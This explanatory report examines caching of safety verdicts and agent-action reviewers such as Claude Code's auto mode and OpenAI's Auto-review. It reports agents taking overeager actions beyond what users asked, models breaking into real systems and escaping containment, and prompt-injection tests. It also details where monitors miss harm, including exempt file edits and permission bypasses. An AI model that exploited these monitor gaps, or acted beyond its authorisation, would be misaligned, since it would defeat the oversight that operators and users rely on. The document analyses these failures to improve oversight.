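People also correct wrong blocks much more readily than wrong approvals. A user whose harmless message keeps getting blocked will probably complain, and the operator can delete the entry. But users have no reason to report that their own harmful message got through, and each reuse of the approval skips the review that might have revealed the mistake. Wrong approvals may therefore stay in the cache longer than wrong blocks, which is a reason to give approvals a stricter key and a shorter expiry time.

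The operator can look for hidden errors by reviewing a random sample of the cases that the cache would have settled. Cui, Ma and Tang (2026), in *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent*, use this method in a cache of chatbot answers. If the operator audits a share φ of these cases, each error found represents about (1 − φ)/φ errors missed. With a 5% audit, three errors found would suggest about 57 more. Cui and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average even if the traffic changes.

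Random audits are much less useful when errors are rare. If one reused approval in 10,000 is wrong, 100,000 reuses contain about ten errors, and a 5% audit has a 61% chance of finding none of them. The audit also misses the kinds of errors the reviewer misses, unless a person or a better reviewer does the checking.

After some audits, the system has to decide whether to keep relying on an entry. Many AI memory systems, which store past solutions for reuse, keep a simple score of successes and failures. *Many Steps into One* (Zhou, Rong and colleagues, 2026) shows why this works badly when an entry goes only partly stale. Suppose an entry's failure rate rises from 5% to 25%. If each failure adds one point to a warning score and each success subtracts one, the score still falls by half a point per use on average, so the entry still appears reliable.

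Zhou and colleagues instead weight each outcome by its likelihood ratio, as in Wald's sequential test. In this example, a failure should count about seven times as much as a success. The warning score then falls by 0.6 points per use while the entry is healthy and rises by one point per use once it is stale. At the same risk of discarding a healthy entry, this rule detected the change in about 41 uses, 5.7 times as fast as a rule with equal weights.

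In tests with five language models answering questions about facts that changed, simple counters served 7 to 13.5 times as many stale answers as Zhou and colleagues' method. One stored solution went from always right to right 37% of the time. Their method discarded it after four checks and served 29 stale answers from it. The counters hadn't discarded it by the end of the test and served 2,427.

Establishing trust initially can take even longer. By Zhou and colleagues' formula, telling an entry that is right 99.9% of the time from one that is right 99% takes roughly 445 checked uses, if the operator accepts a 5% risk of trusting the worse one. The system has to keep reviewing throughout that period, so it saves no time. This approach works only for very common cases, because a case that comes up once a day would need more than a year of checks, and something relevant would probably change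 before then.

### A test on agents' actions

The safety reviewer in Yang's *AgentTrust* combines fixed rules with a language model judge. Yang tried replacing the judge with a cache that reused the verdict from the most similar past action. On 98 actions whose danger depended on intent, the cache was right about 58% of the time, roughly the same as always giving the most common verdict. A different embedding method didn't help.

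Raising the similarity threshold didn't help either. A higher threshold usually gives fewer but more reliable matches, but here no threshold, even the strictest, reached 95% accuracy, because a harmful action's nearest neighbour was often its harmless counterpart.

Yang then gave the past cases to the judge as evidence and had it make a new decision each time.

| What the judge received | Accuracy |
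|---|---|
| No past cases | 70% |
| Past cases with the judge's own earlier verdicts | 72% |
| Past cases with correct verdicts | 79% |
| Past cases on which two judges had agreed | 84% |

Storing every earlier verdict barely helped because 30% of them were wrong, and in one category the judge did slightly worse than with no past cases. Storing only verdicts on which two judges agreed cut the share of wrong ones to 3%, but it required a second judgment per stored case and discarded 38% of the candidates. Oddly, this store did better than one with only correct verdicts. The difference is about five actions, so it may be chance, or the cases on which two judges agree may be clearer examples.

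The improvement in accuracy doesn't make review faster, because the judge still has to run every time. Yang saves time by turning verdicts on actions with a recognisable dangerous pattern into fixed rules. In a simulation, this lowered the share of actions that needed the judge from 50% to 44%. But a rule is itself a stored verdict with a broad key, and the existing rules' accuracy fell from 95% on a test set similar to the data they were written for to 48% on a realistic set of new actions, where they missed 53% of the dangerous ones.

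Yang, the only author, assembled the test cases rather than sampling live traffic, and simulated the system's learning by replaying recorded verdicts. The test set paired harmful actions with closely matching harmless ones. Ordinary traffic has many more routine repeats, so a similarity cache would probably score well above 58% there. A higher score wouldn't make the cache safe, because an attacker can try to make a harmful action look routine.

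### Tests on reused answers

The other tests of similarity caches concern chatbot answers, not safety verdicts. The central problem is the same, since an answer that was right for one request can be wrong for a similar one. But the error rates don't transfer to safety review, because wrong answers are usually much more common than harmful cases.

Schroeder and colleagues' vCache lets an operator set a limit, δ, on how often the cache may give a different answer from the one the model would have produced. It estimates a separate relationship between similarity and correctness for each stored answer. If a match has probability p of being correct, the cache must send at least this share of such cases to the model:

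((1 − δ) − p)/(1 − p)

If the error limit is 1% and a match is 95% likely to be correct, vCache gets a new answer in 80% of cases and reuses the cached one in the other 20%. Because 5% of the reused answers are wrong, the overall error rate is 1%. If a match is at least 99% likely to be correct, vCache can always reuse the answer. This probability is only an estimate, so vCache uses a deliberately low one. In Schroeder and colleagues' tests, vCache stayed within its error limits, with up to 12.5 times as many matches as other caches and up to 26 times fewer errors.

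This guarantee is weaker for safety review than it sounds. It covers only agreement with the model, so a verdict cache built this way would repeat the reviewer's mistakes. It also applies to all cases together, so a cache could meet the limit while missing every harmful case. If one case in 1,000 is harmful, a cache that approves everything disagrees with a perfect reviewer only 0.1% of the time, which satisfies a 1% limit. An operator would need a separate limit for cases that the reviewer would block, and collecting enough of those cases would take a great many reviews.

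Cui and colleagues tested vCache independently and found it overcautious. On three collections of requests in random order, it made only 12–55% of the errors its limit allowed. vCache can't reuse an answer until it has checked that answer against at least four later requests, and 33–64% of its decisions involved answers that hadn't yet had four checks. Their own system, Surplus, pools evidence from similar requests. With a 1% error limit, vCache reused answers for 3.5% of web searches and Surplus for 6.9%. A fixed similarity threshold of 0.97 reused answers for 23%, but exceeded the error limit.

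Stricter limits reduce these savings further. With a 0.5% limit, vCache reused answers for 1.9% of searches and Surplus for 3.8%. A safety operator might tolerate only one wrong approval in 10,000, which is 50 times stricter than 0.5%.

Changing traffic can also push errors past the limit. When Cui and colleagues set a threshold using the first tenth of a stream and the topics then changed, the error rate ended at 11 to 13 times the limit. Caches that kept learning did much better, with Surplus staying within its limit in all 15 combinations of data and limit and vCache in 14.

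SafeCache, the system presented in *Beyond Query Similarity* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026), uses similarity only to find a candidate answer. It then lists the conditions under which the stored answer was safe, such as who the user was, what they had permission to do, and the state of any tools involved. If those conditions clearly still hold, it reuses the answer. If it is unclear whether they hold, it may use a language model to check, and otherwise it generates a new answer. An explicit contradiction, such as a permission the user no longer has, rules out reuse without a check, however well everything else matches.

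Pan and colleagues tested this on 3,225 pairs of old and new requests, about half of which needed a new answer. Between 0.18% and 0.42% of the answers SafeCache reused were unsafe, compared with 10–21% for a plain similarity cache and 0.8–6% for a version of vCache with fixed thresholds. SafeCache reused a safe answer in 36–41% of cases, about as often as the other caches. Removing the contradiction check more than doubled the share of unsafe reuse and reduced safe reuse.

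The pairs included permission changes and requests where an earlier refusal might no longer be right, both of which are close to safety verdicts. SafeCache's most cautious setting made no errors on either kind. But it uses hand-written rules that detect only a few kinds of condition, and the test changes were of those kinds. SafeCache also doesn't guarantee that it will meet its error target. With a target of zero unsafe answers, it still reused at least one unsafe answer in 9 of the 20 test runs.

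*Grounded Cache Routing for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Shah, 2026) studies chatbots that look up documents before answering. Its system, GroundedCache, reuses an answer only if the new question is similar to the earlier one, the chatbot has found mostly the same passages, those passages haven't changed, and the answer's main words appear in them. In the hardest test, Shah changed numbers in the documents after the cache had stored its answers.

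| Test with changed documents | Queries answered from the cache | Queries given a wrong cached answer |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions, plain cache | 62.0% | 35.0% |
| Factual questions, GroundedCache | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Conversations, plain cache | 56.5% | 51.5% |
| Conversations, GroundedCache | 2.0% | 1.5% |

GroundedCache gets these results mainly by almost never reusing an answer. In the conversations, three of the four answers it reused were wrong, so its checks were poor at picking out good answers. Averaged over all of Shah's tests, it was only 1.04 to 1.07 times as fast as no cache, while the plain cache was nearly twice as fast as no cache. Even when the same factual questions were repeated and the documents had not changed, its reuse rate was about 4%, compared with 41% for the plain cache. Shah blames a fault in the version check, which reacts to harmless differences in wording,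 and expects a fix to restore most of the lost reuse.

Shah's measure also makes GroundedCache look better than it is, because it counts a wrong answer only if it came from the cache. When a question is repeated and the documents haven't changed, a wrong cached answer usually means the model was wrong the first time. Generating a new answer may produce the same mistake, but the measure would no longer count it.

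### What strict keys give up

*Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out a much stricter rule for reusing a person's approval of an AI agent's proposed action. The system can reuse an approval only if the policy version is unchanged, the context is identical after normalisation, and the approver is still entitled to give that approval. If any condition fails, the case goes back to a person. If the reviewer is a model instead, the last condition could be that the operator still trusts that model.

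Each reuse also creates a new record tied to the current case, and that record must point to an original decision, not to another reuse. Otherwise a system could extend one approval through a series of small changes until it covered something nobody had reviewed.

Bindschaedler and colleagues replayed records of human decisions about proposed code changes, machine translations and writing suggestions to see how often such approvals could be reused. The last column below is derived from their figures.

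| Type of decision | Reviews avoided | Reused decisions that differed from the person's actual decision |
|---|---|---|
| Code changes | 0.9% | about 4% |
| Translations | 16.8% | about 32% |
| Writing suggestions | 72.0% | about 38% |

The key for code changes included the project, the change and the results of automated tests, and it almost never matched. The other keys matched more often, partly because they left out more. The translation key contained the original sentence and the two languages, but not the machine's draft. The writing key contained the preceding text and the prompt template, but not the suggestion that the writer was accepting or rejecting. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that a key must include everything relevant to the decision unless a separate check covers it. The translation and writing keys don't seem to meet that standard, and the researchers describe both as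 stress tests, not as policies to deploy.

A writer may reasonably accept a suggestion one day and reject it the next, so disagreement isn't always an error. But the test couldn't check whether the original reviewers were still entitled to approve anything, because the records didn't show it. Applying that condition would make valid reuse rarer than the table indicates.

Like a cascade, a cache reduces the average delay much more than the longest delays. With a match rate of 0.9%, it would cut the average delay of a one-second review by nine milliseconds. At 72%, the average falls to 0.28 seconds, but the other 28% of cases still take a full second. To get 99% of cases under a half-second deadline, the cache would have to settle at least 99% of them.

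Even a modest match rate can help when the reviewer is busy. In the simple queue described earlier, a cache that settles 16.8% of cases would cut the reviewer's load from 90% to 75%. The average time for the remaining one-second reviews, including waiting, would fall from ten seconds to four. When Cui and colleagues tested caching on real equipment, Surplus cut the average delay by 32% and vCache by 24% at the highest load.

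This benefit disappears if the cache suddenly empties. NVIDIA's cache is held in memory, so its contents are lost when the library restarts. Suppose a cache normally settles half of all cases and the rest take up 60% of the reviewer's capacity. After a restart, the load would rise to 120% of capacity, and the queue would grow until the cache had refilled enough. Reviews would time out in the meantime, which is especially dangerous if the system fails open. NVIDIA suggests a store shared by several machines, which can survive the restart of any one of them. However, a wrong approval in a shared store applies on every machine.

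## Deployed systems that review the actions of AI agents

Auto mode in Anthropic's Claude Code and Auto-review in OpenAI's Codex are two reviewers of coding agents that are in daily use and have published error rates. Both let most actions through without review, use limited reasoning to review the rest, and accept permissions that users stored earlier. In the companies' own tests, they caught between 83% and 99% of dangerous actions. When outsiders tested auto mode on harder cases, it missed most of them.

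Auto mode became the default on Anthropic's individual and team plans in August 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), newer versions of the program start in auto mode on every plan.

### Auto mode, stage by stage

Auto mode allows read-only tools, edits inside the project folder and actions covered by the user's narrower rules without review. The reviewer, which was Claude Sonnet 4.6 when Anthropic published its tests, checks shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and launches of helper agents.

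The first stage is instructed to lean towards blocking and gives a one-token verdict. If it flags an action, the same model then reasons about that action in writing. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work, 52 real "overeager" actions that went beyond what the user wanted, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data elsewhere.

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
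|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic data leaks missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage clears about 95% of the first stage's false alarms, but it also drops some correct flags. The first stage catches 93.4% of overeager actions and the whole cascade catches 83%, so the second stage drops about 11% of the correct flags it receives (1 − 83/93.4). For synthetic leaks, it drops about 4%. In both collections, the first stage had flagged most of the actions that the cascade missed.

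If an agent takes 10,000 harmless actions and ten overeager ones, the first stage alone would catch one more of the ten than the full cascade, but it would also block 810 more harmless actions. A false block usually only makes the agent retry, but auto mode hands control back to the user after 20 blocks in a session. At the first stage's false positive rate of 8.5%, harmless work would reach that limit after about 235 actions on average, compared with 5,000 at the cascade's 0.4%. The second stage therefore makes long sessions possible. For a short job on a production database, the first stage alone might be the better reviewer.

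The 17% is very uncertain because it corresponds to nine misses in 52 cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about 9% to 30%. The share of true flags that the second stage drops could be from about 5% to 23%. (No whole number of misses in 52 gives 6.6%, so Anthropic presumably averaged several runs.) The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so they exclude dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may well be harder for a model to notice too.

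In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had permitted the action. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the reviewer accepted this as consent to a force-push, which overwrites the history on the server. In other cases it relied on the user's earlier approval of a similar action. This is in effect an informal verdict cache whose key omits how much damage the new action could do. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions, but the drawbacks of every version it tried outweighed the benefits.

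Giving the reviewer more to read didn't help either. It did worse on overeager actions when Anthropic included the agent's explanations and tool output. The reviewer missed the fewest of these actions when it saw only the agent's commands, but it also blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Anthropic settled on the commands plus the user's messages. However, if an agent cancels a job the user never named, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked the job up or guessed.

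Anthropic has since added a few selected facts to the reviewer's input. For a command that could discard unsaved work, for instance, the input now includes which files have changed, and for an upload it includes whether the destination is public. After these and other changes, the reviewer's miss rate on synthetic attacks written by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement held on a set of attacks that Anthropic never saw.

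### How auto mode compares with human approval

In the August 2026 study, 1,053 paid testers each worked on a coding task in a prepared environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. Once in each session, the text of a permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Of these 1,053 commands, the testers refused 143 and auto mode blocked 937.

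Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, about 5%, compared with 13.6% overall. Having an equally inattentive person check the commands auto mode allowed would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic reports no false positive rate for either side of the study, which is a large gap because a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The commands were also plainly dangerous, whereas most of the misses in Anthropic's own collection involved judging whether the user had consented. The fall in the testers' attention over a session may be partly a selection effect, because people who click through prompts quickly see more of them, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it timed the dangerous prompt at random.

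Still, other evidence points to approval fatigue. Claude Code users reject only 3% of permission requests but 39% of the plans the agent shows them. Many of the plan rejections are probably about taste rather than safety, but they suggest that people do read what the agent shows them when it asks less often.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded each one for harm. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The rates also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems tend to flag sessions in which auto mode has just blocked something, the auto mode group would include more sessions where no harm occurred, and its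 rate would look lower.

A third comparison concerns prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads, such as a web page, contains instructions meant to hijack it. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 such scenarios ten times each on several models. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09% without a reviewer, or less than one success in 720 attempts, so the test is good evidence that the models resist these attacks but tells us almost nothing about whether auto mode helps. In the same test, auto-review, which OpenAI has since updated, cut the success rate against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from 19% to 5.8%. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, hoped the Claude result was true but wanted more independent confirmation.

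### Independent tests on harder cases

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 tasks where an agent could easily act on the wrong target. For example, a user might ask the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" when the queue also held colleagues' jobs with very similar names. Fixed rules determined which targets the user had authorised. Of the agent's 253 attempts to change something, 142 were unsafe, and auto mode let 115 of those through, a miss rate of 81% (95% confidence interval 74% to 87%).

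The reviewer did not check 93 of the 253 actions (36.8%) because they were edits to files inside the project. Of these, 51 were unsafe, so even a perfect reviewer would have missed 36% of all unsafe actions. Among the 160 actions it reviewed, the reviewer missed 70.3% of the unsafe ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones.

Anthropic's reason for the exemption, that a person can inspect the edits later, makes sense for source code. In these tests, however, the project folder held files that recorded the state of a job queue or a storage system. When the usual command was unavailable, the agent often edited the file directly, which had the same effect as running the command. Most software projects contain no such files, but the exemption is much riskier for those that keep the settings for live servers in the project folder.

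The reviewer did worst on the most precise requests, missing 94% of unsafe actions when the user named a single target, compared with 78% when the request covered a wide range. Part of the difference comes from the mix of tasks. Ji and colleagues suspect that the reviewer reacts to the size of a batch instead of checking who owns each target. Checking ownership would require the results of the agent's lookups, which Anthropic withholds from the reviewer to protect it from hostile text.

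Ji and colleagues stress that their 81% miss rate doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, which comes from accidental overreach in real work. They deliberately put authorised and forbidden targets side by side in artificial environments, and tested one agent model with the April 2026 version of auto mode. A language model judged the actions, and a person agreed with it on 44 of 50. An operator whose agents often handle shared resources with similar names should probably expect a miss rate between the two.

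A reviewer that reads only the command can also miss harm in the code that the command runs. For *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 tasks in which a tool with an innocent name deletes or overwrites a protected file. Each task has a harmless version with the same request and command. With auto mode on, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 71.6% when the same agent ran with no reviewer in a simpler program. The reviewer was an OpenAI model and the agent was a Chinese model, so this tests auto mode's design more than the product Anthropic's customers use.

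Wu and colleagues' own system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated container with no network access before reviewing it. The reviewer gets a short report of which files changed, which secrets the command read and where it tried to connect. If the reviewer approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise it restores the earlier state and gives the agent a reason. When Wu and colleagues replaced Claude Code's built-in reviewer with Caper, using the same two models, harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9%. Caper blocked 2.0% of the harmless twins, compared with 3.9% for auto mode.

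They also tested whether a model's predictions of a command's effects could replace observed effects. A reviewer given predicted effects let through even less harm than one given observed effects (3.9% against 7.8%). But it also blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins, compared with 1.0%, because it blocked commands when the predictions left it unsure.

The sandbox adds only about half a second to an allowed command and 1.5 seconds to a blocked one. The reviewer's median delay was about the same with the report as without it (3.2 and 3.3 seconds), but its 95th-percentile delay fell from 11.4 seconds to 6.4, probably because clear evidence leaves a reasoning model with less to work through. A trial run is useful only if the system can undo it, so a command that has to reach a real server can't have one. Code that waits a week before doing damage would also look harmless in the report. Neither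 of Wu and colleagues' test sets included an attacker who adapted to Caper.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

Codex sends an action to a reviewer only when the agent asks to leave the sandbox, so the sandbox does most of the screening that auto mode gives to its first stage. In April 2026 the reviewer was GPT-5.4 Thinking at its low reasoning setting. Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models judged both risk and the user's intentions better, so OpenAI presumably gave up some accuracy for speed or lower cost.

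| | Auto mode | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that skip review | Read-only tools, edits inside the project, actions covered by narrow user rules | Anything the sandbox or a user's rules already allow |
| What the reviewer reads | The user's messages and the agent's commands | Also the agent's visible messages and tool output; it can look things up itself |
| Reasoning | Only after a first-stage flag | Low effort on every review |
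| Stops the agent after | Three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session | Three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews of the same turn |

In OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 actions, the reviewer reviewed 720 and denied seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times.

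The snapshot doesn't show whether the seven denials were right. On a separate sample of requests that users had approved, Auto-review approved 99.1%. If the users were always right, its false positive rate was 0.9%. At that rate it would deny six or seven of 720 harmless actions, so all seven denials could have been mistakes. But users' approval is a poor standard, since Anthropic's testers approved 86% of dangerous commands. Some of the refusals counted as mistakes in the separate sample may have been correct. Nobody has reported how many of the 713 approvals were wrong.

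OpenAI measured recall on test sets it had mostly built itself. Auto-review denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. Including injections that delete or alter data lowers the second figure to 90.2%. Trębacz and colleagues say that most of these extra misses weren't serious enough to block, and that the researchers often agreed with the reviewer.

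On a harder set of whole sessions, recall was 96.1%, but a session counts as a success if the reviewer denies at least one action in it, which is much easier than denying every harmful action. For example, a reviewer with an independent 28% chance of catching each of ten harmful actions in a session would deny at least one of them 96% of the time.

Halting after repeated denials limits how often an agent can try again. Suppose an agent attempts only harmful actions until three denials in a row stop it. If a reviewer catches 83% of such attempts and its verdicts are independent, at least one of the first three gets through 43% of the time. At 90.3% recall, the chance is 26%. The real chances are lower if the agent repeats the same action, since the reviewer will usually repeat its verdict. But after a denial both systems tell the agent to look for another way, so the next attempt may be different.

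Auto mode counts total denials over the whole session, so a very long session will eventually reach the limit of 20 through false alarms alone. Auto-review counts only denials in the last 50 reviews, where ten false alarms are extremely unlikely, and resets the count each turn.

Auto-review reports timeouts separately from denials. According to OpenAI, any result other than a denial resets the count of consecutive denials. Read literally, that includes timeouts, so an overloaded reviewer could take longer to halt an agent that keeps misbehaving.

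OpenAI doesn't publish the time limit, how often reviews exceed it, or how long they usually take, although it tracks the added delay internally. Anthropic publishes no delays for auto mode either. The two companies' figures show what each reviewer catches at one setting, but not how many more dangerous actions it would catch with another second per review. They also can't show how often either system misses harm in live use, because someone would first have to find the misses. Trębacz and colleagues add that a model deliberately hiding its intentions could write a request that looks harmless, or could act inside the sandbox, which Auto-review doesn't check.

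### Standing permissions as stored verdicts

A standing permission rule is a verdict cache that the user fills by hand. In June 2026, 49.5% of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one rule allowing shell commands, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. By Anthropic's count, 5% of these rules allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off altogether.

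These permissions differ a good deal in what they match and how long they last.

| Permission | Cache key | Expires |
|---|---|---|
| "Allow every command beginning with python" | One word | When the user removes the rule |
| Approval for a session in Codex | The type of action | At the end of the session |
| Override of an Auto-review denial | The exact action in the same context | After one retry |

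The session-wide approval is a reasonable compromise on expiry, because less can change in an afternoon than in a year. Its cache key is still broad, because it matches any later request of the same type. A user who approves one network request may be thinking of a particular website, and a later request may send something quite different.

OpenAI advises users to write rules that match several words of a command, such as the command that runs a project's tests, instead of a single word. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) gives examples from the company's own use. One rule allows commands that list or describe what is running on Kubernetes, the server-management system, because they change nothing. But a command of the same form can display stored passwords. Unless another control prevents this, even a narrow key that matches only read-only commands omits information a reviewer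 would want.

Auto mode suspends only the broadest permission rules. Narrow ones, such as permission to run a code formatter, stay in force, and Anthropic acknowledges that its list of dangerous rules will always be incomplete. The broad rules remain in the user's settings and apply again as soon as the user leaves auto mode, so someone who switches modes to get past one block also restores every suspended approval.

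A project can include its own settings, so someone who downloads a stranger's code might also download the stranger's permissions. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, a project's settings cannot turn on auto mode or switch off permission checks.

Auto mode also has standing refusals. It never approves sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even if the user asks, and organisations can add their own refusals. To carry out a refused action, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. An expiry time matters less for a stored refusal like this than for a stored approval, because a user who is wrongly blocked will notice.

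### Review after the action

A reviewer that works after the fact can read a whole session and take longer to judge it, but it can't prevent the first harmful action. How much further harm it can prevent depends on how soon somebody acts on its verdict.

Anthropic has Claude assess each conversation immediately after replying. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) explain in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* that the system adds a short instruction, and the model writes a brief assessment that includes the type of harm and a priority for human review. The conversation is already in the prompt cache, so the model only has to read the instruction and write a few tokens. This adds less than 2% to the compute, according to *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, whereas some separate reviewers use nearly a quarter as much compute as the system they monitor.

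In tests on Claude Fable 5, with false positives held to 1%, self-assessment caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger reviewer had marked as possible misuse and 94% of those marked as high priority. These figures measure agreement with another model, so they don't account for harm that both models overlook. A user who misleads the model during the conversation may also mislead its self-assessment.

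A false positive rate of 1% would be impractical if every flag blocked somebody. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, self-assessment of a million conversations would correctly flag 780 and wrongly flag about 10,000. Delaying the review solves much of this problem, because the system can combine flags. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic groups flags by organisation each night and sends accounts with several high-priority flags to its safety team. If a customer has 20 harmless conversations in a day and false alarms are independent, the chance of three or more flags is only about 0.1%. A customer with 20 harmful conversations would average nearly 16 flags. In practice false alarms cluster, since a security researcher may ask alarming questions all day, but repeated flags are still much better evidence of harm than a single flag.

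Anthropic also tried self-assessment as a real-time filter. According to 凤凰网, it lowered attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, because each block showed them which message had triggered it and they could rephrase. Reviewing replies after they are sent doesn't give attackers this signal, but it also doesn't stop the harmful reply from going out.

OpenAI reviews the work of its internal coding agents within 30 minutes. An agent that acts every ten seconds could take 180 actions in that time. Stopping an agent is a separate step that has its own delay and can fail. In September 2026, a research model got out of a restricted training environment through a gap in network filtering, and the kill switch failed, as reported in TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI has since built a central system that can cut off a job's model output within 35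 seconds of a halt order, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

The 35 seconds start only when a person or an automated system orders the halt. If detection took 30 minutes and the halt 35 seconds, the halt would account for about 2% of the total, and making it faster would barely reduce the harm. The two figures come from different systems, one for coding agents and one for training jobs, so adding them would not give OpenAI's actual response time. They do suggest that noticing the problem usually takes longer than stopping it.

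Anthropic saves compute on internal monitoring by reading only a sample of internal traffic. The monitoring appendix of its *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes one monitor that reads an agent's inputs and outputs. The monitor covered 25% of high-impact actions by common coding agents, 0.2% of other internal traffic that used tools, and about 0.02% of the rest. A second stage removed false alarms and passed about 50 sessions a week to researchers.

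A single high-impact action therefore had a 75% chance of being left out of the sample. An agent that took ten of them, sampled independently, would have had only a 6% chance of avoiding the monitor. For ten actions in the traffic sampled at 0.2%, the chance was 98%. The monitor covers more text than these rates imply, because each sampled action comes with the earlier part of the session. Roughly half of the text from the common coding agents reached it at some point. Sampling works better against repeated misbehaviour than against one irreversible act. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company has since extended offline monitoring to most other internal uses of agents based on its frontier models.

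The slowest reviews are searches of old records. In July 2026 Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real outside systems. The tests should have had no internet access, but a setup error had connected them. In August the company found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that the scan had left out. Those transcripts had never reached a reviewer, so a better second stage would not have helped, as with anything a first stage misses.

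Anthropic then ran a much larger cascade, described in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The first stage searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found all four known incidents again and no others as serious. That is reassuring about the most obvious cases, but four incidents are too few to estimate recall precisely. A search that catches only 40% of such incidents would still find all four about one time in 40, so a standard 95% confidence interval for recall runs from roughly 40% to 100%.

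## Records from content moderation: matching banks, staged review and legal deadlines

Social media platforms receive the same harmful images and videos over and over. To avoid reviewing every copy afresh, many keep *matching banks*, which are verdict caches for images and videos. With a bank, one human decision can block a million copies at upload or, if the decision is wrong, delete a harmless picture wherever anyone posts it. For new material, platforms use cascades much like those that review AI agents. Governments also set deadlines for platforms, measured in hours rather than seconds.

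### How a matching bank works

An ordinary hash, such as the one in NVIDIA's cache, changes completely if one character or pixel changes. A *perceptual hash* changes only slightly when a picture is altered slightly, so a resized or compressed copy still matches. PDQ, a perceptual hash that Facebook released for public use in 2019, shrinks a picture to a 64-by-64 grid of brightness values and measures how strongly the grid contains each of 256 wave patterns. It records a one for each pattern above the median strength and a zero for the rest, giving a 256-bit fingerprint.

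To compare two pictures, the system counts the bits that differ, and a common setting treats 31 or fewer as a match. If every bit were random, unrelated pictures would differ in about 128. False matches are more likely than this suggests because real pictures often share features, such as a bright sky above dark ground.

The bank stores each fingerprint with an instruction. Meta's banks can delete a matching post, cover it with a warning screen, or leave it alone if a reviewer has marked the picture as harmless, according to *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), a ruling by the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to decide disputed moderation cases. Some banks check only new uploads, while others also search existing posts. Those that search existing posts can apply today's verdict to a post from years ago, when the news and the poster's reasons may have been different.

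The fingerprint leaves out the caption, the person posting and the purpose. This hardly matters for images of child sexual abuse, which are illegal whoever posts them, but much more for a picture of a criminal gang's emblem, which might appear in propaganda, a news report or a joke.

### A cartoon that stayed in the bank

In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a comment with a cartoon that imitated the National Police crest and showed three officers beating a figure on the ground. Meta removed the comment 16 months later, in January 2022, when only three people had viewed it. It did so because the cartoon matched an image that a reviewer had wrongly added to a matching bank for criminal organisations.

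After the user appealed, Meta dropped its original reason for removing the comment but kept it down under a different rule, against inciting violence. Once the Oversight Board had taken the case, Meta accepted that both decisions were wrong and restored the comment, about a month after removing it.

Other users filed 215 appeals against removals of the same cartoon, and 210 of them (98%) succeeded. Each time, a reviewer decided that the cartoon broke no rule, but it stayed in the bank and could trigger further removals. Meta did not take it out of the bank, or reverse the remaining removals and the penalties on users' accounts, until the Board intervened.

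Meta had two safeguards that should have helped. One required two reviewers to agree before an image was added to this kind of bank. If each reviewer wrongly flagged one harmless picture in 100 and their errors were independent, both would flag the same harmless picture only once in 10,000. But a police crest with batons and blood could easily mislead two hurried reviewers in the same way.

The other safeguard, an alert for images with many successful appeals, did reach Meta's engineers around the time of the removal, but a month later nobody had reviewed the image. The evidence that it had been banked by mistake was already overwhelming. If appeals against correctly banked images succeeded 20% of the time (an invented figure), the chance of five successes in a row would be about one in 3,000, and this image had 210 successful appeals. Better statistics wouldn't have helped much, because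 nobody had the job of acting on the alert.

The number of appeals also understates the damage, since many people don't appeal. If one affected user in 20 did, 215 appeals would mean 4,300 removals. Meta went through a lengthy process to verify the true number, but barred the Board from publishing it.

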